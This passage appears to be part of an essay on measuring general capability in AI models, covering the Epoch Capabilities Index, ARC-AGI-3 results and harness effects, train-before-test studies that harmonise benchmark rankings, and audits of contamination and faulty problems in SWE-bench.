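*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes between estimating a model's benchmark score from a few questions and filling in its score on a benchmark it hasn't taken. Filling in a missing score is closer to what Spearman's principle implies is possible, because the model need not have answered any questions from that benchmark.

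The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to summarise a model's results on many benchmarks in one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which the index applies to updated data on a different scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The published capability estimates are 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%.

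A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

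Like Spearman's model, this one has a single underlying dimension. But it is a stronger claim, because it predicts an AI system's actual score as well as its standing among other systems.

For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average, and for those with more than 40 it accounted for 81%. These figures measure how well the formula fits, not how well it predicts. The average model had only about seven scores, so each score considerably influenced the capability estimate that the formula then used to "predict" it. To test prediction, researchers would have to hide some scores before estimating the models' capabilities.

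Ho and colleagues checked their capability scores against an outside measure, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which is based on how long people need for the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. When they used single benchmarks instead, the median variation explained was 62% among the 18 benchmarks with enough data. This supports the idea that a varied battery predicts better than a typical single test, although models improved on both measures over time, so release date alone would explain part of the result.

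Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, predicted the time horizon worse than guessing the average would have. This is surprising if, as Ackerman argued, the best predictor resembles the task. But SWE-bench Verified dates from August 2024, so the models with scores on it are probably mostly recent and close in ability, which makes any prediction harder.

The single number also did not capture differences between companies, including the pattern that Epoch AI called Claudiness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the number predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

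The choice of benchmarks also affects the index, which is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had answered any new questions. The same problem arises on a larger scale when deciding how much weight to give each kind of task in an unlimited range of possible tasks.

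To predict scores on a new benchmark from the index, a tester needs the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which she can estimate only after some models have taken it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which examines predictions of missing scores on 133 benchmarks, lists too few observed scores and too few closely related benchmarks among the possible sources of error. A new kind of benchmark is likely to have both problems.

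### A new kind of task

ARC-AGI-3 is such a benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). (The ARC science questions in *metabench* are unrelated.) In earlier versions, a system had to find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the new version the first major change of format since 2019 and says it requires new abilities such as exploration, memory and working out a goal.

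The benchmark consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes select a cell, but receives no instructions. She has to find out what her actions do, work out the aim, and then complete a series of levels that combine what she has learned so far. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Of the 135 games, 110 are private so that developers can't prepare for them.

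The Foundation reports that humans can solve every game, though not necessarily that everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation accepted it if at least two completed all its levels at the first attempt. For many games, six or more people did.

The scoring rewards efficiency. If a strong but typical human player needs *h* actions to complete a level and a model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is

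(h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25%. It can earn a small bonus for beating the human figure, but the bonus can't make up for unfinished levels. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

At the release in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores come from 55 of the private games, so completing the first level of one game as efficiently as the human player adds 1/15 × 1/55, or about 0.12 percentage points. The top score is equivalent to about four such levels, and the gaps between neighbouring models to only one or two.

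### Order and level

Near-zero scores for every model don't refute the positive manifold, because correlations don't depend on the overall level of performance. If the most capable of the four models scored 0.50% and the least capable 0.10%, ARC-AGI-3 could correlate highly with general ability even though none of them could play the games. But with gaps this small, the order could be due to chance, so the March scores provide almost no information about the benchmark's loading on the general factor.

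They do show that nobody could tell from a general score what the models could do. According to the Foundation's own paper, current models excelled at reasoning and could automate a good deal of programming. Someone who knew only that these were among the strongest models could have guessed that they would beat weaker models at the games, but not that they would complete almost none of the levels.

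A single ranking also can't cover both people and models. Most people would score lower than these models on graduate-level science questions but higher on ARC-AGI-3. If a researcher combined the scores of a hundred ordinary people with those of a hundred such models, the two tests would probably correlate negatively, even if they correlated positively within each group. A general factor found among models therefore can't be used to predict which human jobs they can do.

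The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to predict levels, but it couldn't have helped much in March, because when every model scores close to zero, very different combinations of difficulty and slope fit almost equally well. Ho and colleagues also warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well. They estimated that the best models' capability was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, raising the best score from 0.5% to 50% would take nearly five years on a benchmark with a slope of 2, but only about six months on one with a slope of 20.

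The rise was very fast. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July 2026, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. A model could reach 30% by completing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as the human player, and 63% with about 1.3 times as many. It could also reach these scores by playing some games perfectly and failing at others.

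If general capability kept rising at 0.55 units a year, the slope would have to be about 20 to account for this increase. The scoring rule may explain some of the steepness, since it squares efficiency and gives the most weight to the last levels, which a model can reach only by completing the earlier ones. Alternatively, the models may have improved at this kind of game much faster than in general, for example because companies trained them for it.

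### Do the later scores follow the general ranking?

So far the models rank as we would expect if there were a general factor. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of these models on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also puts it at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in September, at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. Claude Opus 5 also did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

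This is weak evidence, however. The three best scores, from March, July and September, belong to successively newer models, and newer models do better on almost every test. Even if the order were random, three models would come out in the expected order one time in six. A better test would compare how a dozen or more models released within a few months of one another rank on ARC-AGI-3 and on older benchmarks, once their ARC-AGI-3 scores were well spread out. The four models from March were released close together, but their scores are too near zero for this comparison.

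The level a model reaches also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to a task and may manage its memory or suggest a strategy. Before the release, the Foundation showed hired researchers only three of the public games and had them write harnesses. One harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on a different game. The Foundation took this as a reason to exclude specially designed harnesses from its official results.

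The 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra comes from the harness that the Foundation uses to compare models on equal terms. On the same day, the Foundation reported 99.9% for the same model with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. An evaluator comparing models needs to use the same harness for all of them. A company that wants to know whether a model can do a particular job should test the model with the harness it plans to use, because neither a general score nor a result from another harness can predict how well the model will do.

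## What happens when models are trained for the tests

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. One possible reason is that companies trained their models on similar games. Such training is a problem for Spearman's principle because it can raise a score without raising general ability. If some models have been trained this way more than others, the test's loading on the general factor can fall.

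### Practice in people

People who take an intelligence test a second time usually score higher. *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 studies of retesting, with 26,990 participants in total. If retesting raised general ability, scores should rise most on the tests that load most heavily on it, but they rose least on those tests. After correction for statistical error, the correlation between loadings and gains was −1.00. In a separate study in South Africa, the items of Raven's matrices had lower loadings after participants were trained to solve them.

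The researchers concluded that the gains contained no *g*, but the correlation alone doesn't prove this. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and retesting raises everyone's *g* by 0.2 standard deviations. That adds 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16 to the scores. If familiarity with the tests adds another 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the total gains still correlate at exactly −1 with the loadings. So *g* may have risen a little, as mutualism would allow, but a rise in *g* can't fully explain the gains.

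Practice doesn't always change a loading. If it raises everyone's score equally, all the correlations stay the same. Suppose instead that people differ in how much they have practised, for reasons unrelated to their ability. Add a term *h* for the advantage from practice, so that a score becomes λg + u + h. If *h* is unrelated to the other terms and has a standard deviation of *p*, the variance of the scores grows from 1 to 1 + p², and the loading falls to

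λ / √(1 + p²)

With a *p* of 0.75, a loading of 0.8 falls to 0.64. Two tests with original loadings of 0.8 would correlate at 0.64 without practice, but at only 0.41 with it if practice for one is unrelated to practice for the other. A long, varied battery can still work, because the separate advantages cancel out just as specific factors do.

If the same people have practised for every test, their advantages don't cancel out. With the same numbers, two tests would then correlate at 0.77, so the general factor would look stronger than it did without practice. But even an infinitely long battery would correlate at only 0.73 with *g*, because it would measure a mixture of ability and practice.

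### Buying skill

People have limited time to practise, but Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers face no comparable limit. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, they can give a system any level of skill, and its scores then don't show how well it copes with anything new. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is intelligent, because she wasn't born knowing the game and had to use her general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference, since the program may be unable to learn anything else.

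Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and experience. He tried to measure this efficiency with his ARC puzzles, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3.

Spearman could suggest measuring chess's loading on the general factor again among programs, but this wouldn't solve the problem if some companies trained their models for every test in the battery. Those models would tend to outscore the others on all the tests, so the correlations would be high in that case too.

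Learning a skill through targeted training may also depend on a model's general progress. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers withheld the examples needed for one skill, such as keeping the king safe in chess, and returned them at different points in training. Models that got the examples back early mastered the skill only once their general prediction error had fallen to almost the same level as in models that had the examples from the start. If this holds more widely, even a score that a company has raised by training for the test carries some information about the model's general level.

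The most skilled model is not always the most efficient learner. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports how much language models improved at chess, Go and Hex through experience, and what the learning cost. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level, but its estimated efficiency was 57 percentage points of improvement per $1,000, compared with 298 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures depend partly on what the companies charge, so they don't measure learning ability alone. Still, a ranking by final skill may differ from a ranking by Chollet's definition of intelligence.

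### Training on the test task

A model can be well prepared for a test without having seen its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean adding task-relevant material to a model's training data, such as other multiple-choice exam questions before the model takes MMLU. The paper doesn't treat this as malpractice and distinguishes it from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data.

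Developers can remove contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, and still train a model on the kind of task being tested. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for working at a computer's command line. The researchers compared all of them with 3,251 items from existing benchmarks to find copies and close paraphrases. Even with any matches removed, a model trained on the remaining tasks will be better prepared for a command-line benchmark than a model with no such training.

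When some models have been prepared for a test more than others, the difference can look like progress. On MMLU, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every finished model a little further on the same task-relevant data. After that, old and new models followed the same relationship between computation and accuracy. Sudden jumps in ability at a certain size, which researchers call emergence, also largely disappeared.

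### Giving every model the same training

If unequal preparation also makes benchmarks rank models differently, equal preparation should make the rankings agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 language models from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

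1. Rank the models by their scores as released.
2. Fine-tune a copy of every model on the benchmark's own training examples, which are separate from its test questions. Each model goes through the same examples, at most 50,000 of them, five times.
3. Keep the version of each model that does best on a further set of validation questions.
4. Score these versions on the test questions and rank the models again.

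This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

| | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
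| Agreement between language understanding and science | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Variance due to PC1, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance due to PC1, the 26 Qwen models | 74% | 93% |

Equal training raised agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed, on average, about the order of 24% of model pairs before equal training and 12% after it.

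Training for the tests also made the subject matter less important. After the training, question-answering benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.83 and with common-sense benchmarks at 0.81. The first principal component explained 86% of the variance, so a single number for each model nearly reproduces the whole table of scores. This is what we would expect from Spearman's principle, and it suggests that much of what looked like separate abilities in the released models was unequal preparation for the tests.

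The rise in agreement between benchmarks is better evidence for this than the final level. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and PC1 rose with training compute, so it may largely reflect scale, as in Burnell and colleagues' data. But the same 61 models were tested before and after, so their range of sizes alone can't explain why the benchmark scores agreed more afterward.

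Poor measurement might explain part of the rise. Some of the smaller models probably scored little better than guessing before they had practised a benchmark's format, so their order would have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. This was sensible, but it means the results come from tasks on which fine-tuning works.

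Zhang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had created the agreement or revealed it. They measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, which have had no extra training to follow requests, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after it at 0.78 on average. The common dimension therefore existed before fine-tuning, whether or not it amounts to more than scale. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, perhaps because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

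### Potential and released models

Zhang and colleagues say that their procedure measures a model's potential and does not replace testing the model as released. The new rankings suit a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters, because it wants the model that will be best after training. If the hospital will use the model as released, it needs to know about the gaps in the model's preparation, which the procedure removes before anyone measures them. In either case, a high rank does not show that the letters will be accurate enough.

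The procedure also requires access to a model's weights (its adjustable numbers), or at least the company's permission to fine-tune it, which some companies don't readily give. And many benchmarks no longer come with training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for a separate training set by using reinforcement learning (training by reward) at test time. This method brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together, but it still requires changing the model.

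The results may not carry over to the strongest models. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters. Of the 24 benchmarks, 22 scored models by the probability they assigned to given answers, so hardly any required a model to write its own, and none involved long projects. Frontier models have already had extensive training on many kinds of task, which might leave less inequality in preparation to remove. They are also closer together in ability, so small differences in preparation could affect their ranking more. Only an experiment on those models could show which effect is larger.

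### The audits of SWE-bench

Frontier models have been exposed to some of the questions used to test them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 public software projects, and a model has to repair the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, over 15 turns each time. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem's wording for some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the problem's identification number and produced its description and the repair.

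Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs for lacking details that were not in the problem description. A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except these 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

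The two faults make each other worse. In one problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description left out. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting in its written reasoning, along with the software version that introduced it. Near the top of the scale, models can therefore gain points by having seen the answer, and that kind of unequal advantage lowers a loading. This may be one reason why scores on this benchmark predicted METR's time horizons so badly in Ho and colleagues' analysis. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many points exposure added to each model's score, so nobody can calculate how far the loading has fallen.

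OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its checks had found much less contamination, but later audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, at least 10 points of that 80.3% must come from broken problems, some of which have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes.

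### Would secret or newly written tests help?

OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Questions that nobody has published can't be in the training data, so new or secret tests avoid contamination. But they don't prevent training on the test task, because a company that knows what kind of question to expect can write thousands of its own. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 stop developers from training on those exact games, but not on similar ones.

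As with people, variety helps if companies have prepared for different things. If one company has prepared more thoroughly for every familiar kind of test, the tester needs tasks of a kind that developers did not expect. Such tasks may be too hard to rank the models at first. This happened with ARC-AGI-3, and companies had six months to prepare before its scores spread out. A tester would do better with many unfamiliar tasks of moderate difficulty, each used once and given to all the models at the same time. She would still have to estimate the tasks' loadings from the results.

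Training a model for the tests is not a problem if it also improves the model on tasks that neither the company nor the tester had thought of, because the model has then become more capable in the sense that matters when the range of possible tasks is unlimited. Spearman's principle may fail when training improves performance on everything testers are likely to ask and on little else. A tester can detect this only by asking something unlikely.

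Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check a benchmark that its owner never releases. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its problems and hidden tests. Publishing each set of tasks after a single use would let others look for errors, but the tester would have to keep writing new tasks.
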